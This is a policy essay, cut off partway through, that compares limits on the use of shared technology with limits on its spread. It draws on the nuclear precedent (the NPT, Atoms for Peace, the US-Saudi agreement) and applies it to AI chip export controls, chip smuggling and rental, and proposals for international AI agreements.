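# Limits on the use of a shared technology compared with limits on its spread

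## What limits on use and limits on spread are

A country or company that holds a powerful technology has two broad ways to try to keep others from doing harm with it. It can refuse to share the technology, or it can share it in return for a promise about how the recipient will use it. Governments have faced this choice over nuclear technology since the 1940s, and they now face it over advanced artificial intelligence (AI), where the technology consists of computer chips and trained models.

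A supplier of nuclear reactors can limit their spread by turning a buyer away, or limit their use by selling on a promise of peaceful use, with or without further conditions. A reactor makes electricity, but it also gives its owner trained staff, equipment and material that could help with a bomb. In July 2026 the United States and Saudi Arabia signed an agreement to trade on a promise of peaceful use. NPR's *Trump administration signs commercial nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia* (2026) reports, from an administration memo, that the agreement covers only peaceful cooperation but does not prohibit Saudi Arabia from enriching uranium or reprocessing used fuel, the two processes that can yield bomb material. The United Arab Emirates gave up both in its own 2009 agreement, according to the Cyprus Mail's *US says it reaches nuclear power deal with Saudi Arabia* (2026). The same article notes that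 Saudi Arabia has long said it could turn to China or Russia instead. If it meant this, an American refusal would not have kept reactors out of the country.

The Arab Gulf States Institute expected the U.S.-Saudi nuclear agreement to take effect in December 2026 (*Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, 2026). Any enrichment in Saudi Arabia would still have to wait for a two-year joint study of whether it makes commercial sense.

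### Four terms, and two kinds of use limit

A use limit restricts what holders of a technology may do with it. A spread limit, more commonly called non-proliferation, restricts who may obtain a technology or the inputs needed to make it. A development cap restricts how far anyone, including current holders, may advance a technology.

A technology bargain is a way of getting someone to accept a limit, rather than a limit itself. The supplier shares a technology and the recipient accepts restraint in return. Such bargains are routine in the nuclear trade. According to Mondaq's *United States Opens A New Chapter In Civil Nuclear Cooperation*, the United States has negotiated cooperation agreements like the Saudi one with 50 countries. For AI, such bargains are mostly still proposals. Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023) suggest that an international scheme should certify countries whose AI rules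 meet minimum standards, and that states should restrict exports of specialised AI hardware to countries without the certificate.

Use limits come in two forms. A purpose limit restricts the user's aim, as in "peaceful purposes only". An activity limit restricts an observable act, as in "no reprocessing" or "no training run above a set size". Inspectors can look for a reprocessing plant, but they have to infer an aim from circumstances, such as a plant far larger than the country's reactors need. However, an activity limit forbids the act even when its purpose is peaceful. A country that gives up enrichment, for example, cannot make its own reactor fuel and must rely on foreign sellers.

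The United States uses both kinds of limit. Every US nuclear cooperation agreement must require international inspection of the nuclear material transferred under it, as the Arms Control Association explains in *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal*. Congress has usually also wanted the recipient to forgo enrichment and reprocessing altogether, a condition known as the "gold standard". The Emirates accepted that activity limit, but Saudi Arabia did not.

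A rule that limits the purpose of a technology but not the activity itself can leave users a lot of room. Gokmen (2026), in *Iran says US not complying with nuclear non-proliferation treaty*, quotes a statement by Iran's mission to the United Nations that the law places no restriction on the level of enrichment, so long as international inspectors supervise the work. Iran is an interested party, and it made the statement during a truce in its war with the United States and Israel. Similar readings can be expected under any rule of this kind.

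### The stage at which a rule acts, and who enforces it

In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) classify ways of governing a technology by the stage at which a regime mainly acts (development, proliferation or deployment) and by who enforces it (subnational bodies such as firms and professional associations, national governments, or international organisations). They fill the nine resulting categories largely with precedents from other technologies, including the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites.

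| Stage | Subnational enforcer | National enforcer | Supranational enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Professional guardrails on research (the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA) | Technology caps (Biological Weapons Convention) | International verification (IAEA, Chemical Weapons Convention) |
| Proliferation | Publication norms among researchers | Non-proliferation regime (NPT, the 2015 Iran nuclear agreement, the Australia Group) | International monopoly (the Acheson–Lilienthal plan of 1946, which failed) |
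| Deployment | Soft law, such as professional standards | National standards (commitments on first use of weapons of mass destruction, the EU AI Act) | International regulation (World Trade Organization) |

Development caps belong in the top row, spread limits in the middle one and most use limits at the bottom. The choice of row depends partly on how dangerous people think the technology is. A rule that acts early leaves more chances to catch a failure later, so people who expect catastrophe want to start at development, while people more impressed by the benefits would rather wait for deployment. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that self-interest also plays a part. A state unsure whether it will win a technological race has reason to want limits on the race itself, whereas a state that expects to win tends to prefer rules that keep newcomers out.

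Which column to choose depends on what makes cooperation hard. If everyone would gain from a common standard and the difficulty is agreeing on one, professional norms may be enough. If each party gains by breaking a rule that all would like the others to keep, someone has to reward compliance and penalize violations, usually governments or an international body.

Emery-Xu and colleagues deliberately put the IAEA and the NPT in different rows, although the agency's inspectors check promises that states make under the treaty. In their view, the treaty is a great-power arrangement that spares the leading nuclear states the intrusive checks everyone else accepts, and it would be a mistake to treat it as a precedent for inspecting the leaders. A technology bargain spans more than one cell. They describe a package called "NPT+", which combines a spread limit, norms of use among the few who hold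 the technology, and economic help for the states that go without it.

### Why civil and military nuclear work share steps

Natural uranium is about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that readily sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, and bomb designers generally want about 90 per cent. Enrichment raises the share, now mostly by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges, and the same centrifuges can produce either reactor fuel or bomb material.

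They are also much closer together than the percentages suggest. Take 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, of which 7 are uranium-235. Removing 825 atoms of uranium-238 leaves 7 in 175, or 4 per cent, which is reactor fuel. Removing another 167 leaves 7 in 8, which is nearly weapons grade. More than four-fifths of the sorting is over while the uranium is still ordinary fuel. (Real plants lose some uranium-235 with their waste, and by the industry's own measure of effort the share is nearer two-thirds.)

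Plutonium offers a second route to a bomb. Inside a reactor, some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. The plutonium stays in the intensely radioactive used fuel until someone reprocesses the fuel, which means dissolving it and chemically separating the plutonium. The separated plutonium can go into fresh reactor fuel or into a bomb, so a state that has only reactors is much further from a weapon than a state that also reprocesses.

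Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the grant-maker Longview Philanthropy, argues in Asterisk that highly enriched uranium and plutonium are the limiting factor for any weapons programme, so the plants that make them need special scrutiny. Diversion means moving material or equipment from a permitted use to a forbidden one. The IAEA tries to detect it through safeguards, its system of accounting, seals, cameras and inspections. Breakout time is how long a holder needs to get from permitted activity to the forbidden capability. A stock of reactor-grade uranium beside a working centrifuge plant shortens that time.

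### Chips, training and weights

A current AI model is a very large collection of numbers, stored in a file called the model weights. Training is the computation that produces these numbers, and it uses large numbers of specialised chips, often for months. Inference is the computation that runs the finished model each time someone asks it a question.

Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024) put the cost of the computing power used to train many frontier systems at around $100 million, while a single use of a trained model could cost a few cents. Many more people can therefore run a powerful model than can build one. Developers also need algorithms and data, but those are fairly easy to copy, share or steal. Chips are physical objects with a narrow supply chain, and the most advanced ones depend on lithography machines from one company, ASML.

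This is why people often compare chips to bomb material. Robichaud makes the comparison in Asterisk because outsiders can locate and watch large clusters of servers, though he concedes that it is hard to tell whether their owners are using them for good or ill. I think the comparison has a second difficulty, because model weights, unlike plutonium, can be emailed. Whoever gets a copy of the weights can run the model, alter it and copy it again at almost no cost.

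An owner who wants others to benefit without taking that chance can use structured access, in which the weights stay on the owner's machines and customers send questions and receive answers through a service. The owner can then refuse a request or close an account.

Both forms of use limit can apply to computing. A government might forbid harmful uses of chips, or it might forbid every training run above a set number of operations. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect violations of the first rule to be harder to detect, because an inspector would have to distinguish acceptable computation from unacceptable computation. A size threshold doesn't require that distinction, but a developer may be able to evade it by training more slowly on fewer chips or spreading the work over several sites.

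### What states promise under the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The 1968 NPT, reproduced in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China qualify, and every other member joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

Under Article I of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and not to help or encourage any non-nuclear-weapon state to get them. Under Article II, the other members promise not to receive, make or otherwise acquire such weapons, and not to seek help making them. Both articles cover "other nuclear explosive devices", so a state cannot avoid the ban by calling its device peaceful. To that extent, the ban is an activity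 limit.

Under Article III, non-nuclear-weapon states accept IAEA checks, called safeguards, on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities, wherever they carry these out. The treaty does not require this of the nuclear-weapon states. But all members promise not to supply a non-nuclear-weapon state with nuclear material, or with equipment specially designed to process, use or produce bomb-usable material, unless safeguards apply to the material concerned.

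In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" of all members to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, in conformity with Articles I and II, and commits them to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information. The article does not mention enrichment or reprocessing. Robichaud interprets peaceful purposes as including national programmes of both, which means a state could come very close to having a bomb without breaking any of its promises.

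A member can also leave the treaty under Article X, on three months' notice, if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must explain those events to the other members and the UN Security Council. A state that leaves is no longer bound by its promises under the treaty, but it still has the knowledge its engineers have gained. The members kept the right to withdraw when they agreed in 1995 to extend the treaty indefinitely. India TV's *Explained* recounts that North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and that India, Pakistan and Israel never signed. TASS's *Iran’s Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal* reports that in November 2026 the chairman of the Iranian parliament's national security commission said lawmakers had already drafted and registered withdrawal bills, which parliament would pass once the state decided to leave.

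### One promise, two labels

When a country that already runs reactors and a centrifuge plant makes the Article II promise, it agrees not to turn its nuclear technology into bombs. The promise is a use limit on nuclear technology and also a spread limit on nuclear weapons, because it settles who may obtain them. Both labels are correct, and the choice between them depends on which technology one is describing, not on any fact about the country.

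Emery-Xu and colleagues reasonably classify the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty under proliferation, since its members set out to stop the spread of the bomb. Someone who wants to share a dangerous technology under conditions can just as reasonably cite the treaty as a precedent, because Article IV encourages the spread of reactors. They can agree on everything that happened under the treaty and still draw opposite lessons from it.

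AI rules have the same ambiguity. Suppose a government exports chips on condition that the buyer never trains a model above a certain size. This condition limits the use of the chips and the spread of the most powerful models. If the exporting country accepts the same ceiling, the rule becomes a development cap on models but remains a use limit on chips. Structured access likewise limits the spread of a model's weights, and the owner can also limit how the service is used.

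Two governments could agree on all these terms and still treat the same buyer differently, because they expect different things to happen after the sale. They may disagree about whether states that promised peaceful nuclear use kept the promise and, if so, whether the promise or a lack of interest in the bomb held them back. They may also disagree about whether civil help led to more weapons programmes than there would otherwise have been. A supplier has to know, too, whether anyone could detect a forbidden use before the breakout time ran out. That depends on distinguishability, which is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use, and on integration, which is how widely the technology is used across the armed forces and the economy, and so how much an inspection would reveal. For AI, other open questions are whether conditions on computers, chips and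 models have held after transfer, and whether the leading countries and companies would accept any rule that also bound them.

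## The case for limiting who gets the technology

Much of the case for spread limits rests on the fact that a supplier that refuses a sale does not have to monitor the buyer afterwards. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue at length for their NPT+ package, which they call the only multilateral option with a strong precedent for a powerful military technology. That claim is about what states will agree to rather than what would be safest. They think other AI rules may need such a regime as their foundation, though in some circumstances it would not be enough alone.

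### Why refusing can be easier than supervising

Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that tracking goods between states is less invasive than tracking conduct within them. They expect this to be true of AI hardware and think it may even be true of software. Centrifuges or servers have to be declared when they cross a border, but to learn how the buyer uses them, an inspector has to get inside the buyer's buildings, and states with military secrets resist that.

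Suppliers can also withhold a technology without the recipient's consent, which a promise about use requires. Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal group of exporting states, can withhold missile parts from a country that has made no such promise. Sometimes one supplier can do this alone. The United States could restrict advanced chips on its own because companies along the supply chain depend on American chip-design software and would lose access to it if they broke the rules.

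Then there is what a cheat stands to gain. Suppose two rivals agree to stop developing a weapon and one of them secretly carries on. The cheat may end up with a decisive advantage, so each side will demand intrusive checks or refuse the deal. If the rivals agree only to keep the weapon from everyone else, and a tenth country gets it anyway, they have lost much less. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that the tenth nuclear state changes the balance of power far less than the first did. Great powers can therefore live with weaker verification of a spread limit than of a limit on themselves. (This is how it looks to a great power. A country whose neighbour becomes the tenth may think the change quite large enough.)

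Members of a small group can also police each other more easily. If only five states hold a technology and someone uses it in a forbidden way, there are five suspects. Ordinary espionage can cover that many rivals, and members may need to disclose only their military doctrines, meaning how they intend to use the technology, without opening their arsenals to inspection.

It is in the leading states' own interest to keep newcomers out, and Emery-Xu and colleagues count this as a strength because it makes the regime achievable. They concede that NPT+ would entrench the division between great and small powers, and that this is probably unavoidable.

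### What the excluded countries get

NPT+ combines a limit on spread and norms of use with economic help for the excluded states, such as the civil nuclear assistance that members of the nuclear treaty receive. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest structured access as the equivalent for AI. Such help gives excluded states less reason to undermine the regime, and formally guaranteeing it might persuade weaker states to stay out of a race they would otherwise have joined. Some would probably also want security guarantees, because a state that forgoes a weapon has to rely on someone else for its defence.

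This argument assumes that a country can enjoy the benefits without holding the technology, or at least without the inputs that carry the main risks. That is close to true of nuclear power, since a country can run reactors on purchased fuel. For AI, it depends largely on which chips are needed. If advanced models require specialised processors, a supplier can withhold those and still sell the ordinary chips that the rest of an economy uses. But if ordinary chips are enough, Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a regime based on chips to be difficult or impossible to build.

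The case for limiting who gets the technology also depends on whether its holders will limit themselves. Once the United States and the Soviet Union could each retaliate after a first strike, one more warhead was worth little, and the two could agree to reduce their numbers. If developers still find each more powerful AI system worth some risk, even a small group of them will keep taking those risks, and keeping others out only reduces how many do so. Partial denial may even backfire, because a state with few chips and serious enemies has more reason to skimp on safety to keep up.

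### Chip controls with China on the outside

The United States has made the largest attempt so far to deny others AI technology. Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, dates the first US controls on advanced chips for China to October 2022. The supply chain suits such a policy. According to the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), US companies (mostly Nvidia) design the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all of them in a couple of plants, and three Korean and American companies dominate the market for the fast memory they need. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) think AI resembles nuclear weapons less than people suppose, but even they agree that governments can control computing power.

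American policy differs from NPT+, however. Emery-Xu and colleagues would let the great powers into the club, partly to avoid limiting the computing infrastructure of China or the United States. The American controls exclude China, a great power with its own chip industry, and offer no compensation. Denial is therefore harder under these controls than it would be under NPT+, so their failures are only partial evidence against NPT+.

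### A coalition that need not include everyone

MIRI proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt work towards AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). MIRI expects such a system to cause human extinction if developers build it with anything like present methods. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. They would also move any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) into monitored facilities. These rules would cap development by members. The coalition would also limit the spread of chips and chipmaking machines to countries outside it.

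The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that the agreement can work without every country joining, in reply to the objection that cautious countries would stop while reckless ones carried on. A coalition containing China, the United States and their close allies would control nearly all production of the best chips. Outsiders' existing chips would wear out or become obsolete, and outsiders could not rent replacements from members, whose clusters would be under inspection. Members' citizens could not legally fund, teach or otherwise assist banned research anywhere. Countries that joined would get supervised access to the coalition's computers, and those that stayed out would face trade restrictions. If a country still came close to building superintelligence, the coalition would escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks and then to seizing or disabling the hardware.

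Scher and colleagues also write that a halt must extend to all countries to be effective. The two claims are compatible only because the coalition would impose the halt on countries that had not signed. The halt's effectiveness therefore depends a good deal on whether coalition members would attack a data centre in a country that had broken no promise, perhaps on uncertain intelligence. If they controlled the chip supply, they would face that decision less often, but they could still face it.

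MIRI offers North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world can treat states that defy a norm. North Korea is an awkward choice, since it built nuclear weapons and kept them despite severe sanctions. The nuclear regime survived this because, on the NPT+ argument, a late entrant changes comparatively little. MIRI cannot use that argument, because it holds that a single reckless project in any country could undo the restraint of all the others, which makes the last entrant as dangerous as the first. A similar limit on spread would therefore have to work far better than the nuclear one has.

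### Sellers who want to sell

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect any limit on a technology's spread to weaken over time. Excluded countries pay an economic cost and protest, and firms in the supplier countries lobby for permission to sell to them. This pressure grows as the threat recedes, so a limit may need more upkeep as it comes to seem less necessary. After the Cold War, for example, the looser Wassenaar Arrangement, an informal group of 42 states, replaced the strict committee through which Western states had controlled exports to the communist bloc.

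The chip controls loosened within about three years, without a comparable thaw in relations. According to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*, President Trump cleared Nvidia's H200 chip for sale to China in December 2025, with a 25 per cent fee for the US government, and a January 2026 rule replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies then asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and the Commerce Department approved more than 879,000, about a quarter. The buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies.

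Few of those chips seem to have arrived. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China under the new policy by November 2026, less than a twentieth of the approved number. Nvidia told Reuters that it had since stopped shipping them, as The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* reports. The approvals are good evidence that political support for denial weakened. They say much less about how many chips China gained. (The licences carried conditions, which belong to the discussion of use limits on exported chips.)

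Great powers may also neglect a regime that they still officially support. Emery-Xu and colleagues observe that great powers like to supply their friends and overlook their violations. In their account, the nuclear treaty worked because the great powers made it central to their foreign policy, giving security guarantees to states that complied and threatening those that did not. Chip controls have had far lower priority. Singh reports criticism of the Commerce Secretary because his department did not blacklist Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia has objected to treating a start-up's large order in a friendly country as a warning sign. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* quotes the company as calling such growth plans "an opportunity for America".

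### Smuggled chips and rented ones

Officials do not seem to know even roughly how many restricted chips have reached China, which suggests that goods in transit are not easy to watch. Engadget relays a Bloomberg report that US officials think smugglers have brought in at least 115,000. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that China has received over 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* divides that by the rated power of a single chip to get between 1.5 and 2.1 million chips. The true count would be lower if SemiAnalysis meant the power of whole installations, because some of that power would go to cooling and other server components. But even half of the lower figure would be more than six times the officials' minimum.

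The methods help to explain the uncertainty. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two others over about $2.5 billion worth of servers sold to a company in Southeast Asia. They allege that $510 million worth went on to China, and that the defendants moved identification labels onto substitute servers to deceive auditors. In Taiwan, authorities accuse another group of declaring that servers bound for China were going to Japan. Tom's Hardware reports that 74 of the 130 servers in that case reached China.

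Even a single case can be hard to settle, as with Megaspeed. Grunewald cites reports that the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. An audit by Nvidia found only about 86,000. The missing 50,000 exceeded Grunewald's estimate for all the licensed H200s in mainland China. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them after visiting more warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang had insisted for years that there was no evidence of smuggling. On 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee that he believed it was happening, according to The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips*.

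None of this refutes the claim that goods are easier to watch than conduct, because that claim is comparative and doesn't require monitoring of goods to always work. Nuclear monitoring has had failures too, including South Africa, which Emery-Xu and colleagues say built nuclear weapons undetected. Investigators did find several of the chip shipments, though mostly after the servers had gone. There were also warning signs beforehand. Grunewald notes that in most of the alleged cases a little-known company ordered far more chips than it had any clear use for. The Super Micro servers would have needed over 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, while Thailand, their supposed destination, had only a few hundred megawatts in total. Emery-Xu and colleagues recommend keeping a register of chips or fitting them with location trackers, either of which might have exposed that order sooner.

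A larger gap was that Chinese companies could legally rent time on Nvidia chips in Malaysia or Thailand, because US rules restricted where chips went, not who used them. Singh cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that rented computing could make up a quarter of China's AI capacity by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. Grunewald thinks smuggled and rented chips together probably account for almost half. Both estimates predate any effect of the rule Washington adopted in November 2026 to close this gap.

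That rule requires a supplier to get a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). Chips already installed abroad can fall under the rule if the data centre changes its customers. The United States also now requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Qualifying buyers with US headquarters are excluded (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

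This removes some of the simplicity that made denial attractive. To keep computing power from China, US officials now have to care about what data centres in other countries do with their machines after delivery, and whom they serve. They have added a use limit on third countries to a spread limit on China. Renting out chips also does little to meet the condition that benefits be separable from the technology, because someone who rents a large cluster can train a model on it much as its owner could. Rental is therefore poor compensation for a country that the supplier wants to keep from training. Access to a finished model gives away less.

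### How long denial lasts

China's own chipmakers limit how far a foreign supplier can deny the country AI chips. *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026) puts their share of China's market for AI accelerator servers at 41 per cent in 2025, and Nvidia's at 55 per cent, down from roughly 95 per cent in 2022. These are shares of sales, not counts of chips made, so the Chinese firms' share would have risen even with flat production if imports had fallen. The figures also probably miss much of what smugglers brought in. Still, Nvidia has lost a large part of the market, and with it some of its power to deny China chips.

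Chinese chips are not yet equal to Nvidia's. Analysts told AFP that Nvidia's chips make advanced work faster and easier, and that Chinese developers compensate by using more chips and more electricity, which is cheap in China. In September 2026 Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, moved up the release of its next AI chip by three quarters, to early 2027, and DeepSeek will reportedly train its next major model on Huawei chips. The MIRI team thinks China is making slow progress in copying the supply chain. On this evidence, denying China chips still hinders it, but a country that large can increasingly compensate. Most countries could not, which is why both NPT+ and MIRI's plan look more durable if China takes part.

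Better algorithms also shorten the delay. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a country with 1/*k* of the leader's computing power would reach the same level about log *k* / log 3 years later. The delay would be about two years for a country with a tenth of the leader's computing power and seven or eight months for one with half.

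If Grunewald is right that perfect enforcement would have removed almost half of China's computing power, then by this rule it would have delayed China by somewhat more than half a year. This estimate is crude, because it assumes that improved algorithms reach everybody and leaves out the chips that China would have bought legally without any controls. Counting those chips, the controls as a whole may have caused a considerably longer delay. The estimate also covers only the delay in reaching a fixed level of capability, and the leader keeps advancing in the meantime. That may satisfy a supplier that wants to stay ahead. For MIRI, which fears the level itself, a delay is useful only if people use the time well, and its draft agreement would restrict research on algorithms partly for this reason.

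Open-weight models, which anyone may download, can almost immediately end efforts to keep a particular capability from others. Klyman and Piliero wrote in September 2024 that many models just one generation behind the best were already free online. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Since leading Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models, this estimate is also a rough guide to how soon the public could download something comparable to the best closed American systems. However, it estimates the gap between countries in 2025, not how far open models trailed closed ones in 2026.

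A lag of about that length would reduce what chip controls could achieve. They could delay the next model and limit how many copies of the present one a country can run, because inference needs chips too, but they could not withdraw a model already released. MIRI's threshold of 10²⁴ operations could not do so either. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, both open-weight models, took roughly four and five times that much computation to train, and copies would remain in circulation after a ban on training their successors. Scher and colleagues accept that if a model dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe already existed, governments would also have to control inference, by more invasive means. Singh reports that Chinese developers fear Washington may restrict their open-weight models next. Such a rule could keep American companies from using the models, but everyone who had downloaded the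 weights would still have them.

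## The case for sharing the technology on conditions of use

If refusing to sell a technology only delays its spread, a supplier may do better to share it early, while buyers still need it enough to accept conditions. Writers on AI usually trace this argument to Atoms for Peace, the programme US President Dwight Eisenhower announced in 1953. Eisenhower made only half of the argument, and his officials added the rest over the next few years.

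### Atoms for Peace

In his *Atoms for Peace Speech*, Eisenhower (1953) told the UN General Assembly that the American monopoly on atomic weapons had ended several years earlier. Britain and Canada knew the secret, and the Soviet Union had already exploded a device involving thermonuclear reactions. He expected the knowledge to reach other countries eventually, "possibly all others". He added that the United States could not rely on having the larger arsenal, because an enemy with enough bombs for a surprise attack would probably get some of them through.

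Eisenhower proposed that the governments with nuclear material give some of it to a new international agency. The agency would guard the material and allocate it to agriculture, medicine and electricity for regions short of power. Material in the agency's vaults could not go into its donors' bombs, so the restraint would have fallen mainly on the donors. He asked the recipients for no explicit promise, and he counted it as an advantage that governments could begin the plan without the "irritations and mutual suspicions" of setting up worldwide inspection.

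Officials added inspection when they turned Eisenhower's speech into policy. According to a declassified US history at the National Security Archive, Eisenhower did not mention safeguards, but a plan to move material out of military use implied some way to stop it from moving back. A meeting record at the State Department's Office of the Historian shows that one official asked whether the agency's planned authority to verify stocks meant a right to inspect, and his colleagues told him it did.

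The Soviet Union rejected the pool in April 1954, and *Pravda* attacked it the following month. According to the CIA's *Pravda Article on Atomic Pool Proposal*, the Soviets objected that the plan covered only a small amount of material and would let the arms race continue, and they wanted a ban on atomic weapons first. Moscow never took up the disarmament part of the plan, though it later joined in approving the IAEA's statute, according to a US progress report archived online by the human-rights group ICAAD.

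Supply went ahead, mostly from one country to another. In February 1955 Eisenhower made 20,000 kilograms of uranium-235 available for distribution abroad, and the United States later promised about 11,200 kilograms of it, according to papers in the ICAAD archive. By early 1957 the United States had negotiated 43 bilateral agreements. The programme's official aims, listed in another ICAAD document, included keeping the American lead in peaceful nuclear technology, spreading that technology quickly among friendly countries, forestalling the Soviet Union and preventing diversion.

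These aims depend on each other. A country accepts inspectors because it wants reactors and fuel that it cannot make. Once it can make them, or buy them from a supplier with looser conditions, the original supplier has little left to offer in exchange for inspections. A lead is therefore most useful early on. Soviet competition gave the United States a reason to hurry, but it also gave buyers an alternative, as China and Russia now give Saudi Arabia.

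The main weakness in the argument that everyone will eventually have the technology is that it leaves out how long that would take. If everyone will have it in five years, a supplier that shares it now gives up five years of delay and may gain inspection rights that last much longer. If the wait would have been forty years, the supplier gives up far more, and sharing may itself shorten the wait. Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, and a co-author credit Atoms for Peace with helping to create the IAEA, but also think it sped up the spread of weapons in some cases.

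### Offers of AI in return for restraint

Patrick Roberts, a RAND political scientist who had worked on the nuclear treaty at the State Department, was early to apply the idea to AI. In *AI for Peace*, Roberts (2019) doubts that non-possession and non-transfer can be the guiding principles for AI, because AI code is already too widely available. He would rather offer peaceful applications to countries that accept controls on military ones, such as a rule that a human must bear responsibility for any attack. In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposes a more detailed plan, in which the United States and its democratic allies would lead a club open to most states willing to follow its rules.

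| Proposal | What the suppliers share | What the recipients promise | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenhower | Uranium and fissile material, through an international agency | Nothing explicit in the speech | The agency, which holds and allocates the material |
| Roberts | Peaceful AI applications, for example in medicine and agriculture | To take part in global controls on military AI | Undecided: perhaps mutual inspection of public code and indirect monitoring of the rest |
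| O'Keefe | A choice among subsidised access to advanced models, help in adapting them, computing capacity for inference, local training and cash | To regulate advanced AI at home and help keep high-risk systems from non-members | National regulators, backed by international inspectors, reviews by other members and the intelligence services of the strongest members |

Roberts is not worried about the blank in the last column. Nuclear safeguards were weak at first and grew stronger, and he expects AI inspection to take time too. He also concedes that India and Pakistan used Atoms for Peace technology in their early weapons programmes. A supplier that follows his sequence shares the benefits before anyone knows how to check that recipients are keeping their promise, which is reasonable only if the applications it shares are fairly harmless. A crop-disease classifier probably is, but a general-purpose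 model that can diagnose crop disease among many other things may not be.

O'Keefe relies more on the power to exclude. By his count, the United States and its allies contribute more than 90 per cent of the value of the chip supply chain, and a member that broke the rules could lose access to advanced chips and models. His bargain therefore needs working export controls, enforced in much the same way as under a policy of denial. If non-members can easily smuggle or rent chips, membership is worth less and the threat of expulsion is weaker.

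He also worries that a member that left the agreement or was expelled could keep the chips and model weights it had received. He wants benefits that empower recipients but are safe to have shared even if they defect, though he has no design for them. Most of the items on his list are cautious, since access to a model or to inference capacity can be withdrawn if the recipient breaks its word, but local training and cash already paid cannot.

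O'Keefe reports that some people in the Global South feel the IAEA's benefit-sharing programmes have fallen short of their promises, and he would let recipient states take the lead in deciding what to ask for. He expects competition from Chinese offers with fewer conditions. Minnich (2025), in *Trump, U.S.-China competition*, argues that this rivalry may improve poorer countries' access to technology and their power to bargain for it, and that a lasting settlement between Washington and Beijing could weaken both sides' incentive to trade technology for political support. Suppliers can therefore insist on the strictest conditions when they agree among themselves, but they also have the least reason to be generous then.

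American proposals since 2025 have tended to treat sharing as a way to keep a lead. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommends that the US government help partners get useful AI applications, partly to reduce their demand for advanced computing of their own. It also recommends continued cooperation with the Emirates and Saudi Arabia on data centres, subject to security measures and to safeguards that stop either country from overtaking the United States in AI computing. The recipient would accept a limit on its computing capacity as well as rules of conduct, and the US government would work out the terms with each partner. The Biden administration's "AI diffusion rule", which the Trump administration planned to repeal, instead sorted every country into one of three groups (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

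Some states want American partnership. *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, 2026) reports that Israel and Qatar joined the same American-led AI framework within 48 hours of each other in January 2026. But joining is easier than keeping to the terms when they require a member to forgo something it wants, so it helps to know in advance when a state would still find the bargain worth keeping.

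### A model of the bargain

In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) work out when two rivals would keep such a bargain without a higher authority to enforce it. The paper is a preliminary draft. GovAI, the research centre where Stafford worked, still lists the July 2022 version in *International institutions and agreements*, a list of its publications.

One state, the leader, starts with more discoveries than the other, the laggard. In each period, each state decides whether to do research, which costs 1. Research produces a discovery with probability *ν*, and it may also cause an accident that harms both states, with an expected loss of *λφ* for each. A discovery that both states have gives each of them *α*/2 in every later period, while one that only the leader has gives the leader *α*.

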